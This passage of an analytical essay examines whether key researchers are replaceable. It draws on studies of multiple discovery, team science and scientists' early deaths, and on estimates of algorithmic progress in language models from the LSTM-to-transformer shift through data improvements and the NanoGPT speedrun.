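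Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate lasting advantages from temporary ones among programmers who publish reusable software packages on the code-sharing site GitHub. They measured each contribution by how many other packages came to depend on it, and divided the credit among the people who had worked on it. They then asked how closely the success of two projects by the same person matched when the projects were k places apart in that person's career. If one success merely gives the next a push, the match should fade as k grows. If the person has a permanent advantage, it should level off above zero. They fitted the formula

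r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

where r(k) is the correlation, A is the permanent part, and the second term shrinks with distance because ρ is less than 1. In their main analysis, which covered about 14,000 careers, A was 0.25. This was only about a fifth of A + B, so most of the persistence looked like momentum.

That fraction is not very reliable. The records of which packages depend on which have a gap from January 2020 to August 2022, and Ibrahim and Zaki filled it by drawing a smooth line between the dates on either side, which can look like momentum. When they removed the affected data, the permanent share rose to 35% in one half of their sample and to 100% in the other. They are confident that some people reliably produce more successful software than others, but consider the split between permanent advantage and momentum unsettled. They also avoid calling the permanent part skill, because earlier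 studies found that a contributor's gender and country affect whether GitHub projects accept their code.

### Whether great work rests on minor work

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote around 1930 that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists later named this the Ortega hypothesis. It is a strong form of the accumulation view because it makes a mass of minor discoveries necessary for the great ones.

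Jonathan and Stephen Cole's *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) tested the idea that scientific progress depends on the work of many ordinary researchers by looking at whose work physicists cited. Even physicists with little influence mostly cited a small elite. The Coles concluded that few scientists contribute to progress, and that science could perhaps advance just as fast with fewer people. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010), by Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, ran a much larger test on papers from 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences. If Ortega was right, highly cited papers should cite middling work about as much as other papers do. In every field, highly cited papers relied more heavily than other papers on earlier work that was also highly cited.

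Both results are evidence against Ortega's view, but only if citations fairly record what scientists used. An author who copies references from a well-known paper will credit famous scientists regardless of what the author read. Minor work can also matter indirectly. A celebrated paper may depend on a dozen small measurements that its readers never look up, and someone else's failed experiment may have saved its author a year of work without being mentioned.

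Even if most progress comes from a small number of papers, many people may have been able to write them. If Sinatra and colleagues' variances are accurate and every scientist writes equally many papers, then by a rough calculation the tenth of scientists with the highest Q would write about 44% of the most-cited 1% of papers. The bottom half would write about 11%, and the 40% in between would write the remaining 45%. The top tenth would have a large advantage, but if everyone else left the field, it would lose more than half of its most-cited papers, unless those who remained made the same discoveries later. High-Q physicists also write slightly more papers than others, so the top tenth's true share would be somewhat higher.

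### What happens in teams

These calculations treat each paper as one person's work, which is less and less true. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. Teams' share of the work had grown in nearly every field. Their papers were also cited more often than single authors' papers, and the gap had widened. Teams had come to produce the most exceptional work even in areas where individuals once did.

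In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans compared team sizes across more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They counted a paper as disruptive if later work cited it but not the earlier research it built on, and as developing an existing line if later work cited both. Smaller teams tended to produce disruptive work, while larger teams tended to develop existing lines. This gives some support to people who expect the decisive idea for AGI to come from a handful of researchers. However, small groups may choose different problems, partly because they can't take on those that need a particle accelerator or a very large data centre.

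*Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) compared teams' success with their members' records across 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents, giving every author a score based on citations. Teams did better than people working alone, but the advantage shrank as the gap between members' scores grew. A team's result depended more on its lower-scoring members than on its higher-scoring ones. It was typically close to the harmonic mean of the members' scores, an average that small values pull down strongly.

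Suppose two researchers have scores of 10, two others have scores of 2, and a pair's output is measured by the harmonic mean of its members' scores. If each strong researcher works with a weak one, each pair scores only 3.3, although its ordinary average is 6, and the two pairs total 6.7. If the strong researchers work together and so do the weak ones, the pairs score 10 and 2, for a total of 12, which is nearly twice as much.

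Shockley's model predicts a similar result if each member handles different steps, since one badly done step holds back the whole product, but not if members can always take over the steps that a colleague does poorly. Ahmadpoor and Jones's data can't show which happens, because a leading scientist may give less time to a paper with a junior partner, or take it on mainly to train them. Still, their result fits a small group of uniformly strong researchers better than a single genius surrounded by assistants.

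### Research taste in AI

The argument about talent in AI centres on research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It covers several of Shockley's hurdles, including finding a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result. Forecasters emphasise it because good choices save scarce computing power. *TastyBench toward measuring research taste in LLM* describes it as a multiplier on compute efficiency.

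The AI Futures Project assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers. It gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the top one in a thousand a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of a researcher's choices by about 1.5. Sinatra and colleagues' variances imply a very similar spread for Q among physicists. The table shows both spreads, and the spread due to luck in a single physics paper, as multiples of the median.

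| Position in the distribution | Research taste (assumed) | Physicists' Q | Luck of one physics paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 16% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Top 2% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.7 | 4.1 | 20 |

The match between taste and Q may be a coincidence. Q covers everything that makes a physicist's papers popular, including reputation, while taste is meant to cover only the quality of research decisions.

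Direct evidence about taste is thin. The AI Futures Project surveyed 12 people on how median researchers compare with those at the 90th percentile and those at the very top. It used the answers to check whether each standard deviation makes as much difference near the top as across the upper half. A ratio of 1 would mean that it does. The median was 1.01 if respondents were thinking of a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100. This supports the lognormal shape, but the project advises taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt". The sample is tiny, and respondents were presumably judging colleagues by results that also depended on how much compute each colleague had.

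Researchers may not agree on what good taste is. In a larger exercise, AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals and picked the better one in each. Their first choices matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and the organisers kept only strongly held judgements. AI models generated the proposals, and many of the pairs may have been close in quality. Even so, such low agreement about which project to pursue is a reason to be cautious about specialists' opinions of who has the best taste.

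The figure of 3.7 could also understate how much the best people matter. One critic of the AI Futures model objected that top researchers set the direction for everyone else, so their influence extends beyond their own experiments. Taste is also only one part of the job. Some people who know the AI companies say that plenty of researchers have adequate taste, and that fast, competent engineering matters at least as much. If engineering speed varies as widely as taste and the two are unrelated, the top one in a thousand researchers on the combined measure would be about 6.4 times as productive as the median.

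Taste probably depends on access to computing power as well. People learn which experiments are worth running by running them, so a researcher at a company with many chips gets more practice than an equally gifted one at a university. What they learn may also go out of date as methods change. If so, a researcher who looks irreplaceable today may owe part of their skill to a few recent years at such a company.

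AI tools could make researchers more equal by helping the weaker ones most, or less equal by multiplying the output of those already ahead. The closest to a large test is Ibrahim and Zaki's study of programmers, which compared the same people's work before 2020 and after January 2023. It used an earlier group of programmers to estimate how much careers change with age alone. In the half of the sample reserved for confirming results, the permanent part of people's success, A, rose from 0.29 to 0.38 among 421 programmers. It rose by nearly as much in the earlier group, which had never had the tools. The increases differed by 0.035, with an uncertainty range of −0.22 to +0.23, so a substantial change in either direction is possible. Ibrahim and Zaki also couldn't tell who had used AI, and their data end in September 2025, before the much more capable coding agents of 2026.

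## Whether someone else would have made the discovery

Researchers who differ greatly in skill may still be easy to replace. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable, and listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people seemed to have made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both discovered oxygen, and four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Ogburn thought such cases showed how strongly the knowledge and tools of a period determine what people invent. For example, once people had boats and steam engines, someone was very likely to combine them into a steamboat.

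The usual example is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell applied for his patent in February 1876, hours before Elisha Gray filed a description of a similar device. Both men had come to the idea while working on the same commercial problem, how to send several telegraph messages over one wire. *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* mentions a third claimant, Antonio Meucci, and his "speaking telegraph". It seems that Bell's absence would hardly have delayed the telephone. People now use the case in arguments about AI, including one over whether closing the leading laboratories would delay AGI for long.

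Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He had gone further in 1961, when, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that only those made once need a special explanation. One of his reasons, according to a review by the historian John Hedley Brooke, was that scientists are anxious to publish first because they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon. On this view, a discovery is made only once when its discoverer publishes before the others can finish.

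Secret discoveries allow a fairer test because nobody can copy them. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and others later made the same discoveries independently. This supports Merton, but rediscovery could take decades. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current now called Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published in 1827.

### What lists of multiples leave out

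A list of multiples omits every discovery that nobody duplicated. Ogburn accepted that someone could draw up a striking list of those too, but he thought it would prove little, because people have no reason to invent something again once they know about it. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. If every discovery made only once counts as one that others would have made later, no historical record could show that a discoverer was irreplaceable. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling his own hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". Ogburn did admit that the wheel was an awkward case, because he believed that people had probably invented it only once and he couldn't say what conditions would have made it inevitable.

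Two discoveries on a list may also be similar rather than identical. Ogburn and Thomas credited both Kant and Laplace with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, though they noted that Laplace's version was more scientific in its detail. They left out the circulation of the blood because the rival contributions differed too much. They chose how similar discoveries had to be to count, and a looser standard would have produced a longer list.

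Many entries don't imply a short delay either. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes a method of calculating logarithms that five people found between 1624 and 1806. *Revolutions in Chemistry* quotes Merton's explanation that discoveries made far apart can still be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time", but AGI forecasters need calendar time. *What's in a name?* objects that the state of knowledge can't easily explain rediscoveries that come decades later. Gregor Mendel seems replaceable because three botanists rediscovered his laws of heredity in 1900, but that was about 35 years after he published them in the 1860s.

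Merton was more careful than some of his followers. He pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem, its solution may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He therefore opposed treating duplicated research as waste. Several teams working on one hard problem are more likely to solve it, and a result that two people announce is less likely to go unnoticed.

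### How many multiples chance would produce

In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price compared researchers to a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. They reach at random, so the number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events coincide. The table compares the results with the 264 multiples that Merton collected.

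| Times made | Expected among 1,000 ideas | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 368 | Unknown |
| Once | 368 | Left out |
| Twice | 184 | 179 |
| Three times | 61 | 51 |
| Four times | 15 | 17 |
| Five times or more | 4 | 17 |

Chance alone thus produces about as many doubles and triples as Merton found, even if no particular discovery is inevitable. Over a third of the ideas go unfound. Of the 632 that somebody finds, 368 have a single discoverer, without whom nobody would have found them in the same period.

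The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, treats chance as an alternative to the view that the spirit of the times determines discoveries. In 1986 he published six simulations, some of which let researchers hear about one another's successes or made some ideas easier to find than others. All six produced the same distribution of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person), but they differed in how many ideas nobody found. A forecaster therefore can't use a list of multiples to work out how often a discovery fails to happen.

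The game predicts 4 discoveries in the last row of the table, far fewer than Merton's 17. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess on a larger scale. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had each displaced an older one, meaning later authors tended to cite the new paper instead of the old. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. Discoveries made many times were much more common than a Poisson distribution predicts, both in this sample and in Simonton's collection of 1,434 multiples.

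Li and colleagues' method can't establish their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and only 62% of the displacing papers shared even a field label with the paper they displaced (1.5% would be expected by chance). Li and colleagues also don't check that the discoverers worked independently. They say, for example, that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the structure of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that this kind of citation score can hide simultaneous discoveries when one paper cites the other, and that a single missing citation can move a paper's score from one extreme to the other.

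Still, the excess appears in several collections that different people compiled in different ways. A natural explanation is that many people pursue some ideas while almost nobody pursues others. If so, some discoverers are much easier to replace than others, and the number of rivals has to be estimated for each case.

### A model of the wait

The race that Nora won in the earlier example, with independent researchers and constant chances, follows a simple rule. If r₁ is the first researcher's yearly rate of discovery, r₂ the second's and so on, then

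expected wait in years = 1 ÷ (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Suppose a star has a rate of 0.5 a year and would need two years alone, on average, while twenty ordinary researchers have rates of 0.05 and would each need twenty years. Their rates add up to 1.5, so the expected wait is two-thirds of a year, or 8 months. Without the star, the rates add up to 1 and the expected wait is 12 months. The table repeats the calculation with fewer ordinary researchers.

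| Ordinary researchers | Wait with the star | Wait without the star | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 2 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 16 months | 4 years | 2 years 8 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 10 years | 8 years 4 months |

In the crowded race, doubling the star's rate would raise the delay from 4 months to 6, while halving the number of rivals would raise it to 12. With all the rivals still in the race, the delay can't exceed 12 months however brilliant the star is, because the others would take that long without the star.

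The delay from the star's absence looks larger once the star has won. In the crowded race, an ordinary researcher wins two times out of three, and in those cases the star's absence would have made no difference. When the star wins, the others would have needed another 12 months on average. Histories of science are mostly about winners, so they tend to make the loss look bigger than anyone should have expected beforehand.

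Shared blind spots matter even more. Suppose there is a one in five chance that all twenty ordinary researchers, but not the star, hold a mistaken belief that makes them ten times slower. Their average wait without the star rises from 12 months to about 34, and the delay from the star's absence rises from 4 months to about 23. Most of the star's expected value comes from the unlikely case in which the others share the mistake. An outsider of ordinary ability who didn't hold the belief would also shorten the average wait considerably.

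Computing power affects every researcher's rate of discovery. If a discovery comes from running experiments, and every researcher gets twice as many chips, the waits in the table halve and so do the delays. The star in the crowded race then brings the discovery forward by 2 months instead of 4, despite being equally skilled. Before the necessary chips exist, all the rates may be close to zero, in which case nobody's talent brings the discovery forward by much.

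### When AGI needs several ideas

Suppose AGI needs four ideas, each with twenty ordinary researchers looking for it, and the star works on only one of them. If each idea depends on the one before, finding all four takes 44 months with the star and 48 without, so the star's absence delays AGI by 4 months. If four stars are missing, one for each idea, the delay is 16 months.

If researchers can look for all four ideas at once, AGI arrives when they find the last one. The expected wait is about 23 months with the star and 25 without. The difference is under 2 months because researchers often find the star's idea while they are still looking for another one.

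This protection mostly disappears if only two other people are looking for the star's idea. If researchers look for the four ideas in sequence, losing the star then causes the full delay of 8 years and 4 months. If they look for them in parallel, the delay is still almost 8 years, because they find the other three ideas early but still need the fourth. A forecaster worried about losing key people should look for the necessary idea with the fewest searchers, who may not include anyone famous.

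A necessary idea may also have a substitute. Suppose another group is pursuing a different method that would do the same job, and its rate of discovery is 0.5 per year. If the star is absent and only two people work on the original idea, the expected wait is 20 months, compared with 10 years if there were no substitute. The star's absence then lengthens the expected wait by 9 months. Many ideas that look essential in retrospect may have had substitutes that nobody pursued once the first idea worked.

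### What happened when eminent scientists died

A scientist's unexpected death comes fairly close to rerunning history without them. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly or prematurely while still active. They compared these scientists' co-authors over time with the co-authors of similar scientists who had lived. This mostly avoids the bias that arises because good researchers seek out good collaborators, since the date of a sudden death has little to do with how a colleague's work is going.

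After the death, the co-authors' output, with papers weighted by journal quality, fell by 5–8% on average and didn't recover. The fall was larger for those who worked on similar topics to the scientist. Physical closeness mattered less, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt collaborators more than losing a nearby colleague with good equipment. With an average loss of 6%, the death of a scientist with 50 co-authors would remove the equivalent of three co-authors' output, in addition to the scientist's own.

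Azoulay and Graff Zivin returned to the subject with Christian Fons-Rosen in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), this time to study how outsiders responded. They grouped similar papers to identify the small fields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying early, and compared these with matched fields whose stars had survived. Former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the affected fields. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and within roughly five years their extra papers had made up for the collaborators' decline.

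The newcomers' additional papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. Many came from people who hadn't been active in the field before and who drew on different earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star who was still around. They were also less likely to enter fields where the star's collaborators formed a close group or held influential positions.

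These results suggest that other researchers can replace a star's contribution to a field's total output. They are weaker evidence about any one discovery, because the newcomers didn't continue the star's programme. If AGI could be reached by many routes, such newcomers would be good replacements, but if it needs the specific idea the star was working on, their papers might not help at all. The stars had also published a great deal before they died, and losing someone after thirty years of published work is very different from never having had their early papers.

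When the leader of a group of life scientists dies, the group may also lose that person's grants. An AI company that loses a researcher keeps its chips, and colleagues can immediately use them for other experiments. That should make individual researchers easier to replace at AI companies, provided their colleagues know which experiments to run.

### Backpropagation and the Transformer

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, using the chain rule from calculus to work backwards through the layers from the output. Engineers in control theory were using related calculations by the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural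 networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986, when they showed in *Nature* that networks could use it to learn useful internal representations.

By the mid-1980s, losing any one of these people would probably have delayed the method by a year or so at most. But 16 years had passed since Linnainmaa's thesis, and 12 since Werbos's. As with Mendel, somebody had made the discovery and most of the people who needed it hadn't noticed. Merton's argument for redundancy applies here because each rediscovery gave the idea another chance to be noticed. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams may have been much harder to replace as advocates of the method than as its inventors.

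Better advocacy in 1970 might still have achieved little, because computers were too slow. The result that convinced most of the field came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a large network trained by backpropagation on two graphics chips. For much of the time in between, the field lacked computing power and data, which one more brilliant theorist could not have supplied.

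The Transformer is a harder case. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017, and its gain in efficiency was large enough that a long delay would have mattered. But most of its parts already existed. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention for machine translation in 2014. Attention lets a network give more weight to the relevant words in a sentence, but their network still read words one after another, so it could not make full use of modern chips, which can do many calculations at once. In 2016 a team at Google used attention to compare pairs of sentences without reading them word by word. In May 2017 researchers at Facebook published a translation system that also processed words in parallel, by combining attention with a method from image recognition.

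None of these earlier systems had the same design as the Transformer, which went further by relying almost entirely on attention. Jürgen Schmidhuber has pointed to his own work from the early 1990s, which is mathematically close to a simplified form of attention. Whether that makes the Transformer a multiple discovery depends on how much two discoveries can differ and still count as the same. Ogburn and Thomas had this problem with Kant and Laplace.

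The Google team trained its largest translation model in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. Many companies and some universities could have afforded that in 2017, so the cost of computing did not limit the experiment to a few rivals. With Facebook so close behind, a delay of one or two years without the Google team seems more plausible than a delay of ten, although this is a judgement.

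Someone might also have found a substitute for the Transformer. Later designs, such as Mamba in 2023, matched Transformers of similar size on some language tasks while handling long texts with less computation. But Mamba's designers already knew what a good language model could do and had the Transformer to compare theirs with, so their success doesn't show how quickly anyone would have found Mamba if the Transformer hadn't existed.

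### Reasoning models and copying

Knowing that a solution exists makes it much easier to find. Simonton recounts an informal experiment by Herbert Simon, who told eight applied mathematicians over lunch that he had data fitting one kind of curve at small values and another at large ones. He asked for a smooth function to fit both. Five produced one within minutes, without realising it was Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, which had helped him win a Nobel Prize. Simon took this as a sign that discovery is ordinary problem solving. But he had already done much of the work of discovery by selecting the data, describing the pattern and implying that an answer existed.

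OpenAI gave its competitors a similar hint in September 2024. Its o1 model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and did far better than earlier models on difficult mathematics and programming problems. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users and did not publish the training recipe. But it did reveal that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. It also revealed that results kept improving with more training and more time spent reasoning.

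On 20 January 2025, about four months later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Both companies reported results close to o1's on several mathematics tests and explained their methods, which were similar and surprisingly simple. They rewarded the model mainly for reaching correct final answers, without the elaborate search procedures that many researchers had expected to need. DeepSeek later reported that R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, excluding the much higher cost of the model it started from.

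DeepSeek and Moonshot probably worked out many details independently of each other, but neither was independent of OpenAI, though a modern Ogburn and Thomas might list this as a discovery made three times. Both companies knew that long chains of reasoning worked, that reinforcement learning could produce them, and roughly how good the result could be. The four months therefore measure how fast a competitor could copy a known success, not how soon someone would have found the method if OpenAI had never tried.

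In the waiting-time model, if o1's release let competitors drop nine out of ten approaches as unpromising, it made them ten times faster, so an average wait of four months after the release would correspond to 40 months without it. But DeepSeek had already used reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics in a paper from February 2024, seven months before o1. If it was on course to build R1 anyway, o1's release may have saved it very little time.

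In November 2023, news reports described an internal OpenAI project that had made progress on mathematical problems. If this was an early form of the work behind o1, OpenAI had the idea for about ten months before it released the model, and nobody else released an equivalent in that time. This adds only a little evidence that competitors were far behind. Even if it would have taken only a year on average for one of them to find the method independently, there was a 43% chance that none would do so in ten months.

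## Few large discoveries or many small ones

One discovery can contribute more than all the others from the same decade combined, even if rivals would soon have made it. Researchers have estimated how much more efficient language model training has become since 2012 and tried to trace the total gain to particular discoveries.

The usual total is a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The estimate comes from the work of Ho and colleagues, who collected test results for more than 200 language models and fitted them to a formula of roughly this kind:

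prediction error = A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters in the model (the numbers that training adjusts), D is the amount of text it learns from, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues treated each model as if N and D were larger than they were, by a percentage that compounds every year. The best-fitting rate implies that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 380 at the slow end of that range and about 17 million at the fast end.

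The formula also assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, so the fit would have spread the gain evenly over the years even if a single discovery in 2017 had produced most of it. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents could change, as they might after a major discovery, and these predicted the data about equally well. The total gain could therefore have come from a few large discoveries or from hundreds of small ones.

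### Taking the total apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual discoveries by training a small transformer, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Going back to the older position for the step that rescales the network's internal signals increased the compute needed by 87%. An older optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text, increased it by 67%, and an older way of marking word order increased it by 44%. Some changes hardly mattered, such as the choice of schedule for slowing down learning towards the end of training, which made a difference of less than 5%.

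Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the network design that came before the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer directly with the older design, they found only a 7.9-fold improvement. They suggest that a model's parts work best with others of the same generation, and compare replacing a single part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Multiplying the gains that different research teams report for their own improvements may likewise overestimate what the teams achieved together.

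Gundlach and colleagues then added other studies' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data. The total was only about 76-fold, 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain. They proposed that the missing gains come from changes that help more as models get bigger, whose benefits would mostly not show up in experiments on small models.

Their main candidate is the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running memory of what it has read. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

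LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: error = 86.2 × C^−0.093

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and the error excludes the part no model could remove. The transformer's error falls faster as C grows because its exponent is more negative. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extended to the larger amounts of training compute used in 2017, the curves imply a gap of about 77-fold. By a rough calculation, the gap about doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, even without new inventions.

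The other candidate is balanced scaling, which means dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text in the right proportion. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into model size. Under this rule, a budget ten times larger meant a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times more text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that the two should grow about equally, so each would become roughly 3.2 times larger. The mistake in the earlier rule wasted little compute in small models and much more in large ones.

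Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to a typical large training budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Because gains multiply, each one's share in the table is based on its logarithm.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balanced scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
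| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The two large changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The last row includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. That twofold figure comes from other studies.

The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. A long tail of small improvements could fill that gap. If gains multiplied fully, 38 changes worth 5% each would be enough. The two large changes would then still make up about 72% of the whole, down from 88%.

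### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters. By a rough calculation, the 2023 compute budget was tens of thousands of times larger than any Gundlach and colleagues used, so a small error in the curves becomes a large error in the result. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range.

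A more serious problem is that the LSTMs may have been less well tuned than the transformers. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. With equally careful tuning at every size, the gap might be smaller. However, earlier studies also found a large gap. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain to the transformer, and another group estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ operations. The figure for balanced scaling is also uncertain because it assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

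If the result is right, a laboratory's gain from better methods depends heavily on how much computing power it uses. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone training with 10¹⁶ operations may have gained only 20-fold from better algorithms, while companies using the most computing power gained several thousand-fold. The 20-fold gain is smaller than the 32-fold improvement expected over a decade from Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years. The computing power used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and this growth may have produced much of the steady progress that Ho and colleagues measured.

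Measured progress also depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all using the same methods. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary transformers, it stays twice as efficient throughout, which means no progress over time. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend would predict gains that nobody using transformers will notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the importance of such scale-dependent changes as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from past progress.

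### Doubts about the smooth trend

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, used Gundlach and colleagues' results in a broader criticism of estimates of smooth progress. He believes the transformer was an important discovery, but that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have probably added less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He says he has no experience training language models.

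Byrnes was disputing both the eight-month figure and an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wrote in 2025 that better methods were probably making training about four times more efficient each year. He said companies often found gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and every once in a while tenfold. By that description, large and small discoveries might matter equally, because about thirteen 1.2-fold gains equal a tenfold one and Amodei didn't say how many of each kind companies had found.

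Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, then buys many more. The chips now spend longer waiting for one another, and utilization drops to 40%. After months of work, engineers bring it back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times faster. Anyone who measures growth in computing power by the number of chips has already assumed that they work as well as before, so multiplying by 1.5 counts the gain twice. A reader of Byrnes's post collected published figures for several large training runs, and they fit this account. Utilization was 30% in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in runs from 2022 to 2025.

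This weakens Amodei's estimate, but it doesn't support the view that a few discoveries account for all the progress. The engineers did a great deal of necessary work that barely shows up in efficiency statistics, so a history of AI based on those statistics would understate how much many small advances contributed.

The same reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens more. One of the paper's authors replied that it aimed to explain gains up to 2023 and that most of the missing innovations came later. Another reader pointed out that experiments on such small models could easily miss gains that appear in larger ones. The second reader added that Ho and colleagues had data on models of many sizes from the same years, so their method could in principle separate the effect of better methods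 from that of bigger budgets. In practice, methods improved and budgets grew so closely together that the results are very noisy.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the original estimate, has since accepted much of this. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of changes, and that most of it might come from better data. Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* makes the stronger claim that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that growth in compute can't explain.

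Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, 2026) compares the effects of better data and better model designs in an experiment. The older data came from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about nine billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer data came from a 2025 collection of web text that had been filtered far more carefully. Better data made the larger difference, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that most progress up to 2024 was just data engineering. Data work looks more like a series of small improvements than a few large discoveries, since it consists largely of extracting, sorting and checking text.

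Whether progress seems to come from a few large discoveries or many small ones depends heavily on the starting date, as Byrnes's own example shows. In 2019 OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has since matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, faster software 2.5 and better data 8. No single discovery dominates this list, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. An account that began in 2012 would also include the transformer's arrival.

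### A contest with a public record

The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest described earlier, documents small gains in much more detail. Entrants all use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it predicts web text to a fixed accuracy. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed and who changed it.

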